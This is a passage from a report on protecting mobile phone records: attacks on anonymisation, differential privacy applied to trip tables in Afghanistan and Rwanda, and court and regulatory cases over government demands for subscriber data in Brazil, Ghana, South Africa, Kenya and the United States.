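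The researchers tested the attack on artificial phone records for two million people, built from real data on human behaviour and the locations of British antennas. The attacker knew six places and times for each target and had to work out whether the target had also been at another place and time. The attack was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version limited to 32 questions per person could target only 55% of people but was right about 92% of the time for those people, so a limit on the number of questions would have to be very strict to prevent the attack.

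Diffix's designers had said that the French data-protection authority considered its output anonymous and that a German testing body had certified it. When Gadotti and colleagues showed them an early version of the attack, the designers replied that the conditions for it were rarely met in practice. The researchers then developed the version above, which checks whether those conditions hold. They tested it on their own copy of Diffix, built from its published description, rather than on a customer's live system. Even so, the university team found a flaw that official approval had not revealed.

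Suggested defences against the attack include watching for suspicious series of questions, suspending accounts, charging for each question and allowing fewer kinds of condition. The attack depends on being able to add meaningless conditions to a question, so a fixed list of approved questions, as in OPAL, would block it. Analysts with a new problem would then have to wait for approval.

### Noise with a guarantee

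Differential privacy also adds noise, but it starts from a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn. Let D be a set of records and D′ the same set without one person. A procedure M that publishes a result is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon), called the privacy loss, sets the strength of the promise. With ε = 0.1, no result is more than 1.11 times as likely with a person's data as without it. With ε = 1, the factor is 2.7.

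For a table of trips, the operator keeps at most T trips per person, chosen at random, and adds noise to each entry. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). The scale b is T/ε, and the typical error (the standard deviation) is √2 × b. If one person's trips change an entry from c to c′, the probability of any published value for that entry changes by a factor of at most e^(|c − c′|/b). One person can change the entries by at most T in total, so the probability of any published table changes by a factor of at most e^(T/b) = e^ε.

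If each person contributes at most five trips and ε is 1, the noise has a scale of 5 and a typical error of about 7 trips, whatever the size of the count.

| True number of trips | Range that holds the published number 95% of the time | Typical error as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −3 to 27 | 59% |
| 35 | 20 to 50 | 20% |
| 412 | 397 to 427 | 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 4,985 to 5,015 | 0.14% |

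The noise the operator adds is large relative to a count of 12 but barely changes a count of 5,000. If the operator also replaces every result below 15 with zero, the count of 12 is published as zero about 70% of the time and as 15 or more otherwise. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a small published figure describes anybody.

#### How much noise defeats an attack

The formula also limits membership inference, an attack that tests whether a person's records are included in a total. An attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time, whatever method or outside information they use.

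| Total privacy loss (ε) | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 7 | 99.9% |

Under differential privacy, a total privacy loss of 1 or less gives useful protection, and a total of 7 guarantees almost nothing. The losses from separate releases add up, so the total has to cover everything the operator publishes about the same people.

The hourly tower counts that Guan and colleagues attacked show how much noise this can require. Most entries in the table were zero. If one of the 1,000 people in it made 100 calls in the month, keeping the privacy loss to 1 would mean a typical error of about 141 in every entry. That would make the table worthless, so no setting makes it both safe and useful. The operator has to publish counts for larger areas and longer periods instead.

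### Noisy trip tables in Afghanistan and Rwanda

Kohli and colleagues tested whether noisy trip tables still lead to the right decisions in a crisis. They built daily trip tables from one operator's 2020 records in Afghanistan, which covered about seven million subscribers over 305 days. They added Laplace noise, rounded the results and replaced counts below 15 with zero. In most tests they set T, the number of trips protected per person, to 1, which protects any single trip but not everything a person does.

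They then simulated epidemics that began in Kabul, in Hirat or in a random place. An official would impose restrictions in an area once a model based on the trip tables put infections there above 20%. The table shows how often the noisy data led to the same daily decision as the original data.

| Privacy loss per trip (ε) | Provinces | Districts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90–98% | 64–83% |
| 0.5 | 96–99% | 72–91% |
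| 1 | 97–99% | 77–91% |

Noise does little harm to province-level data but a good deal to district-level data, where each entry contains fewer trips. Decisions were also less accurate when the epidemic began in Hirat, where about 3,700 trips started on an average day, than in Kabul, where about 18,600 did. Noise therefore does the most harm in regions with fewer people or fewer phones.

The researchers also looked at displacement after the 2015 battle of Kunduz in Afghanistan and the 2008 Lake Kivu earthquake in Rwanda. With ε at 0.5, the total number of trips out of the affected areas in the noisy tables differed from the original figure by 2.5% to 8.3%, and was usually too low because small counts had been deleted. The tables were 90% to 100% accurate in identifying the three areas that mattered most. Protecting all of a person's trips instead of single trips sometimes made the tables much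 less accurate. For Kunduz, the error at province level rose from about 2% to between 15% and 18%, although for Lake Kivu it fell slightly.

All these figures compare noisy phone data with the original phone data. If the original data leaves out people without phones, the noisy data does too, so a 99% match does not mean the decision was right.

#### What the guarantee was worth

With T set to 1, a subscriber's privacy loss is ε multiplied by the number of trips that person makes. Over the 305 days, the average Afghan subscriber made 14 trips between provinces and 52 between districts, so with ε at 0.5 the total loss was 7 for the province tables and 26 for the district tables. The loss is an exponent in the formula, so a loss of 7 lets an attacker learn up to e^7, or about 1,100, times as much as without the person's data. Kohli and colleagues interpret it as at most 7 times as much. For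 the district tables the factor is about 200 billion, which is effectively no limit. Subscribers who travel more than average lose more privacy.

A short release is much safer. In the week after the Lake Kivu earthquake, the average privacy loss was 0.77 for the larger areas and 1.44 for the smaller ones, or factors of about 2 and 4. The researchers compare their losses with those of Google's public Covid-19 mobility reports, which were 2.64 a day and would have reached 805 over 305 days. This comparison is better evidence that Google's guarantee was weak over a long period than that theirs was strong.

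They also attacked their own tables, using the method that Pyrgelis and colleagues had developed for London travel cards. On the original tables, the attack had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.63, only a little better than guessing, and noise lowered this by 0 to 3%. Most of the practical protection in this test therefore came from the size of the areas, since the tables gave totals for whole districts and provinces. The noise mainly guards against better attacks in the future, and only if the operator keeps the total privacy loss low.

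An operator can limit privacy loss by counting each person less often. If it counted each subscriber at most once a month, as a move from one home area to another, ten monthly tables, each with a privacy loss (ε) of 0.1, would have a total loss of 1. The typical error would be about 14 people per entry, which would be tolerable for a district that thousands of people leave, but not for a village.

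There is no agreed way to choose ε. Kohli and colleagues suggest starting from the largest error a programme can accept. If officials want 95% confidence that the noise moves an entry by no more than 10 trips, ε must be at least 0.285 per trip. This rule is workable for officials, but it sets accuracy first and leaves subscribers with whatever privacy remains. A regulator could instead fix a yearly limit on total privacy loss and let the ministry decide which tables to use it on.

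### Why noise cannot choose who gets aid

Adding noise to a trip table works because the official wants to know about a district, and no one person's records affect the answer much. An aid programme wants to know about one person, but differential privacy limits how much that person's records can affect the result. If A41F's records were replaced with a rich trader's, a differentially private score for A41F would have to stay nearly the same.

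With ε at 1, differential privacy would limit a poor applicant's chance of a "yes" to 2.7 times the chance the same applicant would have with a rich person's phone records. A programme that wrongly paid 10% of its better-off applicants could therefore reach at most 27% of its poorest ones. Novissi's phone score reached 47% of the poorest people in rural Togo, and a lottery would have reached 30%. The same limit applies to credit scoring. Noise could protect the survey respondents whose answers train a wealth model, but not the people the model scores.

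For these uses, the operator can still limit the data it releases. Under the alternative described earlier for Novissi, it would score only applicants who had agreed. It could do this on its own servers and send the ministry only a "yes" or "no" for each applicant. The ministry would still hold a list of people classed as poor, and no software on the operator's side can control how the ministry uses that list.

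## Laws, regulators and courts

An operator can keep its records on its own servers and release only totals, but these precautions fail if a government orders it to hand the records over. Governments in Ghana, Brazil and South Africa issued such orders in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. In Kenya, the telecommunications regulator was already in court over its plan to connect a monitoring system to operators' networks. All four disputes produced judgments or official statements, so readers can trace much of what happened to the data.

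| Country | What the state wanted | Legal basis | Who intervened | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Names, addresses and phone numbers of all telecom customers | Emergency decree | Bar association and political parties, then the Supreme Court | Court blocked the transfer within a week |
| Ghana | Subscribers' personal details, including mobile money | Presidential order under a 2008 telecoms law | One subscriber, then the High Court | Court barred part of the demand after 16 months and ordered deletion; no confirmation that it happened |
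| South Africa | Locations of people with Covid-19 and their contacts | Disaster regulations | A retired judge, later the data-protection regulator | Health department says it destroyed the data; regulator asked for proof |
| Kenya | A system on operators' networks to detect counterfeit phones | The telecoms regulator's own powers | An activist, then the High Court | Court blocked the system in 2018; an appeal court let it go ahead in 2020 |

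### Brazil: stopped before the transfer

On 17 April 2020 Brazil's government issued Provisional Measure 954, which required phone companies to give the national statistics agency, IBGE, the name, address and phone number of every customer. A provisional measure is a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress adopts it. According to the Brazilian news site Congresso em Foco, IBGE wanted to interview people by phone for its main household survey, which measures unemployment.

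The list would have covered about 226 million customers. The survey interviews around 211,000 households a quarter, so the agency would have received about 1,000 entries for each household it needed to call. The list did not contain CDRs, but anyone who held CDRs with real phone numbers could have used it to match those numbers to names.

The decree gave the agency three days to set out a procedure. The Partido Socialista Brasileiro (2020), a political party, told the Supreme Court that the agency's rules had appeared in the official gazette on 22 April, and repeated its request for an injunction. The bar association, the Conselho Federal da OAB (2020), filed an urgent petition warning that a ruling might come too late. It asked the court to at least stop the agency from requesting the data until the judges had considered the case.

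Justice Rosa Weber suspended the decree on 24 April. She told the agency not to request the data and to withdraw any request it had already sent. She objected that the decree did not specify what the data were for and included no technical safeguards against leaks or misuse. The full court upheld her order in May by ten votes to one, and the decree lapsed in August.

Brazil's 2018 data-protection law had not yet taken effect, so the Supremo Tribunal Federal relied on the constitution's protection of private life. In a later vote, a justice of the court cited these rulings as having widened people's control over their personal information. In February 2022 Brazil added the protection of personal data to its constitution.

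### Ghana: part of the demand struck out

Ghana's president signed Executive Instrument 63, the *Emergency Communications System Instrument, 2020* (Government of Ghana, 2020), on 23 March 2020. It directed operators to give the state their subscribers' personal information, which the government said it needed to trace people exposed to Covid-19. It also provided for linked central registers of SIM cards and handsets, which have no obvious connection with an epidemic.

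Kelni GVG, a private contractor, asked the operators for the data. It runs the "common platform", which the state uses to monitor the industry. In 2018 the operators' trade body had said the platform could tap the content of calls, according to Global Voices.

Francis Kwarteng Arthur, a lawyer with Vodafone and MTN numbers, sued both operators, the contractor, the telecoms regulator and the attorney general. According to Ghana's Court of Appeal (2023), Vodafone told the lower court that the instrument was lawful and that the emergency required everyone to act promptly. MTN said that it would disclose personal information only in accordance with the law, and that it had worked with the regulator on ways to comply without endangering subscribers' privacy. Neither operator asked the court to strike down the demand.

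On 22 July 2021, the High Court found the instrument lawful as far as it covered information needed for contact tracing, but removed the parts that covered mobile money and merchant codes. The contractor had requested the mobile money details "unhashed", meaning that identities would not be replaced with codes. The judge also found that asking for details of subscribers' international roaming interfered with their privacy. She awarded Arthur 20,000 cedis each from the contractor and the regulator and 10,000 from Vodafone, a total of about $8,500 at the time.

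Press reports disagree about how far the order went. According to Citi Newsroom's *Stop collecting personal details of mobile phone subscribers* (2021), the court told the regulator to stop collecting subscribers' personal information, delete what it had within 14 days and report back. MyJoyOnline describes a narrower order, in which the court told operators not to release mobile money and "outbound" details. The passages that the Court of Appeal quotes fit the narrower version better, because the judge had approved collection for contact tracing. The appeal judgment does not mention deletion, and no public document appears to confirm that the data was deleted.

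Only the regulator appealed, mainly against the damages, arguing that Arthur had not asked for any and had shown no loss. Ghana's Court of Appeal rejected this in February 2023, so a Ghanaian subscriber can win compensation for a privacy violation without proving a loss. But the court also set aside an order that the president amend the instrument within 12 months because, the judges said, courts may strike down a rule but cannot compel the government to write a new one.

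### South Africa: a judge written into the rules

Donnelly's *Can we trust big brother?* analyses South Africa's regulations of 2 April 2020, which included a safeguard from the start. The regulations created a tracing database with the name, identity number, address and phone number of everyone tested for Covid-19, and the names of their contacts. The head of the health department could also order operators to supply the past or current movements of anyone reasonably suspected of having the disease or of having met someone who did. An operator that refused could be fined and its staff imprisoned for up to six months, and the regulations gave the operator no way to appeal.

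Police in South Africa normally need a magistrate's permission to obtain stored location records, and a High Court judge's to follow someone in real time. The regulations removed this step and replaced it with three controls:

- Officials could use the location data only for contact tracing.
- The department had to send Kate O'Regan, a retired Constitutional Court judge, a weekly list of everyone whose movements it had obtained.
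- Within six weeks of the end of the national state of disaster, the department had to notify these people and either destroy the data or remove everything that could identify anyone.

Justice Kate O'Regan, South Africa's COVID-19 designate judge, saw the lists after the department had received the data, so she could not block a request. She could recommend changes to ministers, according to the South African Government's *Minister Ronald Lamola appoints Justice Kate O’regan as Coronavirus COVID-19 Designate Judge*. She could direct officials to take further steps only at the end.

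Donnelly finds other gaps. The regulations did not limit how many days of one person's movements officials could request, although only the days when that person might have been infectious mattered. Tower data are also too coarse to show who stood close to whom, so it is doubtful that they suited contact tracing. McDonald's similar objection about Ebola applies better to South Africa, because officials there wanted to find individual contacts.

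The state of disaster ended on 5 April 2022, which gave the department until mid-May. The department then got into a dispute with the Information Regulator, the country's data-protection authority. Research Professional News reports that the regulator had been asking since May 2022 what had happened to the data, and that it referred the department to its enforcement committee in February 2023. The department replied that it had destroyed the data and blamed "miscommunication". According to MedicalBrief, a senior official said his colleagues had reported in full to O'Regan in May 2022, but the regulator replied that it was entitled to a separate report.

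According to NGO Pulse, the regulator asked for evidence that the data had been destroyed and for the report O'Regan had recommended from an outside security firm on how well the government had protected the data. An outside check would be more useful than a department's statement about its own servers, because deleting a database does not remove copies already made.

### Kenya: a case that ran out of parties

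The Communications Authority of Kenya wanted to install a Device Management System on operators' networks to find counterfeit phones. The Authority says the system can record only a handset's identification number and the phone numbers used with it, according to Business Daily's *Regulator allowed to install mobile phone spying gadget*. Safaricom, the largest operator, feared that the system would also give access to other customer data.

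Even on the regulator's account, the list would be sensitive because it would show which SIM cards had been in the same handset. That would link a person's private second number to the one that friends and officials know.

In 2017, the activist Okiyah Omtatah challenged the Kenyan regulator's plan for a Device Management System. The High Court stopped the plan in April 2018 because it infringed privacy, exceeded the regulator's powers and had involved too little public consultation, according to *Unpacking the Device Management System (DMS) Judgement* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Kenya had no data-protection act at the time.

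Kenya's Court of Appeal (2020) reversed the result on 24 April 2020, the same day that Weber suspended the Brazilian decree. It let the regulator continue on the condition that it consulted the public on the system's rules. One issue in the appeal was whether the challenge had come too early, before there was any system to judge. If subscribers must wait until a system has started to copy records, a court can no longer prevent the disclosure. In Brazil the judges acted on a decree that the agency had only begun to carry out.

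The Law Society of Kenya took the case to the Supreme Court of Kenya, which dismissed the appeal in April 2023. According to K24 TV, the judges treated the society as a stranger to the case because it had not taken part in the lower courts. They therefore did not decide whether the system violated privacy. The society then complained to the East African Court of Justice (Muthoni, 2023, *LSK seeks Arusha's help in case over gadget that snoops on calls*).

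### Data-protection laws and the bodies that enforce them

These lawsuits were exceptional. Subscribers ordinarily depend on a data-protection law and an authority that enforces it, and the authority often comes long after the law.

Togo passed its data protection law in October 2019, five months before Novissi began. The decree organising the data protection authority came in December 2020, after registration for the rural payments had opened, and the authority began work only after those payments had ended. The researchers and the government had duties under the law when they scored the country's phone numbers, but no working regulator could check whether they met those duties.

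African Union member states adopted the Malabo Convention, the union's data-protection treaty, in June 2014, but it needed 15 ratifications and came into force only in June 2023. Countries that ratify it must pass a data-protection law, set up an independent authority and require a legitimate purpose for using personal data. The first 15 included Togo and Ghana but not Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. National laws can make exceptions for state security, defence and criminal prosecution, and the convention did not create a court where a subscriber could complain. Its practical value therefore lies mostly in the national laws it encourages.

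#### What Kenya and Nigeria have punished

Regulators in Kenya and Nigeria have acted mainly against phone-app lenders, which copied borrowers' contact lists and messaged their friends and relatives when a payment was late. The table compares three such fines with the largest penalty Nigeria has imposed on an operator.

| Company | Regulator's complaint | Year | Fine | Approximate value then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
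| Soko Loan, Nigeria | Misuse of borrowers' data and contacts | 2021 | 10 million naira | $24,000 |
| Whitepath, Kenya | Use of people's contact details without consent | 2023 | 5 million shillings | $37,000 |
| Mulla Pride, Kenya | Threatening messages to people whose details it got from others | 2023 | 2.975 million shillings | $20,000 |
| MTN Nigeria | Failure to disconnect improperly registered SIM cards | 2015 | 1.04 trillion naira, later cut to 330 billion | $5.2 billion, later $1.7 billion |

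MTN finished paying its fine in 2019. The fine, for holding too little information about its customers' identities, was tens of thousands of times larger than any of those for misusing personal data. A Nigerian operator comparing the two risks would have had good reason to collect more identity details.

Kenya's act limits the data commissioner's fines to 5 million shillings or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, so Whitepath received the maximum. The same maximum would be trivial for a company the size of Safaricom. The lenders' fines are recorded as imposed, which does not mean that the companies paid them.

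Misuse of contact lists is easier to police than scoring based on call detail records (CDRs), because people notice it. Many complained when a stranger told them about a cousin's debt, but a subscriber refused a loan because of a CDR-based score would see no sign of misuse to report.

#### South Africa and Ghana

South Africa's regulator took years to use its powers. The country passed its data-protection act in 2013 and created the regulator in 2016, but the act became binding only in July 2021. Engineering News' *Landmark Information Regulator fine sets the tone for SA data protection* describes the first penalty, imposed ten years after the act was passed on the justice department, which had ignored an order to improve its security after a 2021 data breach. The regulator was still issuing orders in 2026, including one to a Johannesburg college in May, according to Information Regulator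 South Africa's *Enforcement Notices*.

Ghana's courts have held mobile operators responsible for careless handling of identity records. The Supreme Court case *Elorm Kwami Gorni vrs Vodafone Ghana Limited & 2 Ors*, decided in 2026, arose from a national exercise to register some 40 million subscribers. The majority rejected a dissenting judge's view that Vodafone had responded reasonably by removing the disputed number within 20 days of the complaint. According to Modern Ghana's *Ghana's Supreme Court Strengthens Privacy Rights in Landmark SIM Registratin Case*, the ruling means that people may go to court without first exhausting a company's complaints procedure, and that judges should not demand an impossible standard of proof when the company holds the records. The second point matters for anyone who suspects misuse of call detail records, since only the operator can see who opened them.

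### What the rules miss

Many laws protect the content of calls more strictly than the records of them. According to the Global Network Initiative (2017), a senior police officer in Ghana who wanted an operator to intercept communications under the anti-terrorism act needed the attorney general's written consent and a court order. The telecommunications act had a lighter rule that let the regulator and certain public authorities obtain traffic data and subscriber information, which include some of the most revealing data an operator holds.

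The US Supreme Court recognised this problem in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). As Donnelly recounts, the authorities had obtained 12,898 location points for one suspect over 127 days, an average of 101 a day. The court held that they had needed a warrant. South Africa's regulations show how easily governments can set aside such a requirement in an emergency.

A warrant rule also works only if the police follow it and the operator insists on it. In October 2024 Kenya's *Daily Nation* newspaper reported that security agencies had obtained call records and locations from Safaricom's systems without court orders. Safaricom denied this and said it released customer data only when the law required it. Subscribers cannot tell which account is right, because nobody notifies them when an officer accesses their records.

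Data-protection law often does not cover security agencies. India's law, for example, does not apply to the agencies its government exempts. Newer rules also widen what state bodies can ask for. India's Telecom Cyber Security Rules of November 2024 let the central government require operators to supply traffic data, and other data except the content of messages, to protect networks. Zambia passed a Cyber Security Act in April 2025, which the US embassy in Lusaka warned Americans allowed sweeping interception. Zambia's government replied that officials would still need a warrant. Both measures are newer than their countries' data-protection acts, so subscribers can gain rights against phone companies while the state gains access to the same records.

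The sale of records by insiders is a different problem because it is already illegal in most places. In 2019 a Kenyan customer, Benedict Kabugi, sued Safaricom over an alleged leak of data on 11.5 million subscribers, including their betting activity. He said someone had offered to sell him the data. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting who can search its records, logging each search and checking the logs. A data-sharing agreement with a ministry or a university does not protect against such sales, because the insider selling the data is not a party to it. Villagers in Togo who feared jealous spouses and neighbours might reasonably worry more about a clerk who will look up one number for a small bribe than about a foreign intelligence agency.

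### The American carriers

The United States has a telecommunications regulator with investigators and the power to propose large fines, which most of these countries lack, but punishing the sale of customers' locations still took years. The carriers had sold access to intermediaries, which resold it. *Verizon cannot claw back its $47mn location data fine* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one intermediary, LocationSmart, left a demonstration online that could find almost any mobile phone in North America, that another company, Securus, sold locations to law enforcement, and that reporters paid a bounty hunter $300 to locate a test phone.

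The Federal Communications Commission told four US carriers in February 2020 that they had probably broken the law. In April 2024 it fined T-Mobile $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint, by then part of T-Mobile, $12 million. The FCC (2024) said the carriers had shared customers' locations without their consent and had kept doing so without reasonable safeguards.

The carriers paid, then argued that the Commission had violated their right to a jury trial. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, and another rejected the same argument from Verizon. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the Commission. The docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission, et al., Petitioners v. AT&T, Inc* (2025) shows that the justices reversed the ruling for AT&T and affirmed the one against Verizon.

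The FCC's Supreme Court victory weakened the agency in one respect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) explains that the process is constitutional because a fine does not bind anyone until a court enforces it. A carrier can refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue, which may take years or never happen. If the department does sue, the government must prove its whole case again, before a jury if the carrier wants one, and the FCC's findings carry no special weight. The firm still considers the ruling a win for the FCC, because long investigations pressure companies to settle.

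The carriers then asked for refunds, because the original orders had told them to pay within 30 days. The Supreme Court refused to let Verizon pursue a refund in August 2026 and refused T-Mobile on 7 December (Neenan, 2026, *Supreme Court Denies T-Mobile Request to Pursue FCC Fine Refund*). AT&T's claim is still pending, with a hearing due on 2 February 2027. The Commission opposes that claim (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T*) and has defended the fine, even though its chairman voted against it as a commissioner. So $139 million of the roughly $196 million in fines looks settled, leaving AT&T's $57 million in dispute.

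The Supreme Court case was about procedure, not whether selling the locations was illegal. No fine could retrieve the locations that buyers had already received. For subscribers in weakly regulated countries, the American case shows that large penalties are possible, but that even a well-funded regulator can take more than six years to enforce them.

### What the successful challenges had in common

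Timing mattered most. Brazil's Supreme Court acted within a week of the decree, and Kenya's High Court acted before the system was running, so both only had to prohibit collection. Ghana's High Court ruled 16 months after the demand, so the judge had to order deletion. That is much harder to check, because a court can confirm that a handful of operators have sent nothing but cannot easily confirm that no copy of a file survives. South Africa allowed collection and ended up in a dispute over proof.

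None of the four challenges depended on a working data-protection regulator. The courts in Brazil, Ghana and Kenya relied on a constitutional right to privacy, when Brazil's data-protection law had not yet taken effect and Kenya had none. A country can therefore give subscribers some protection before it has a regulator, provided its courts are independent and quick. But a new data-protection law will not help much where judges cannot or will not rule against the government.

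Each challenge also needed someone the court would hear. Brazil's constitution lets the bar association and political parties bring such cases directly. In Ghana, Arthur could sue because the demand covered his own two phone numbers. In Kenya, the case ended when the only party willing to continue had not been a party at the start. Operators were in the best position to object, because they received the demands first and knew what the data could reveal, but in Ghana they defended their compliance.

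When a demand for data had a plausible purpose, courts were more willing to narrow it than to reject it outright. The Ghanaian judge accepted contact tracing as a purpose, asked which data it required, and found that it did not require mobile money data. A similar question would have been useful in South Africa, where nobody had to show that tower records could identify a close contact.

These four cases are not a representative sample, because all the demands became public, either in an official gazette or through a plan that operators and activists could read. Demands from intelligence agencies usually stay secret, and a government with direct access to a network makes no demand that anyone could challenge. Some successful objections also stay hidden, because an operator may persuade a ministry to drop a request, or a regulator may stop a transfer with a phone call, and neither leaves a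 court judgment. We therefore cannot tell from the known cases how often governments that want phone records get them.
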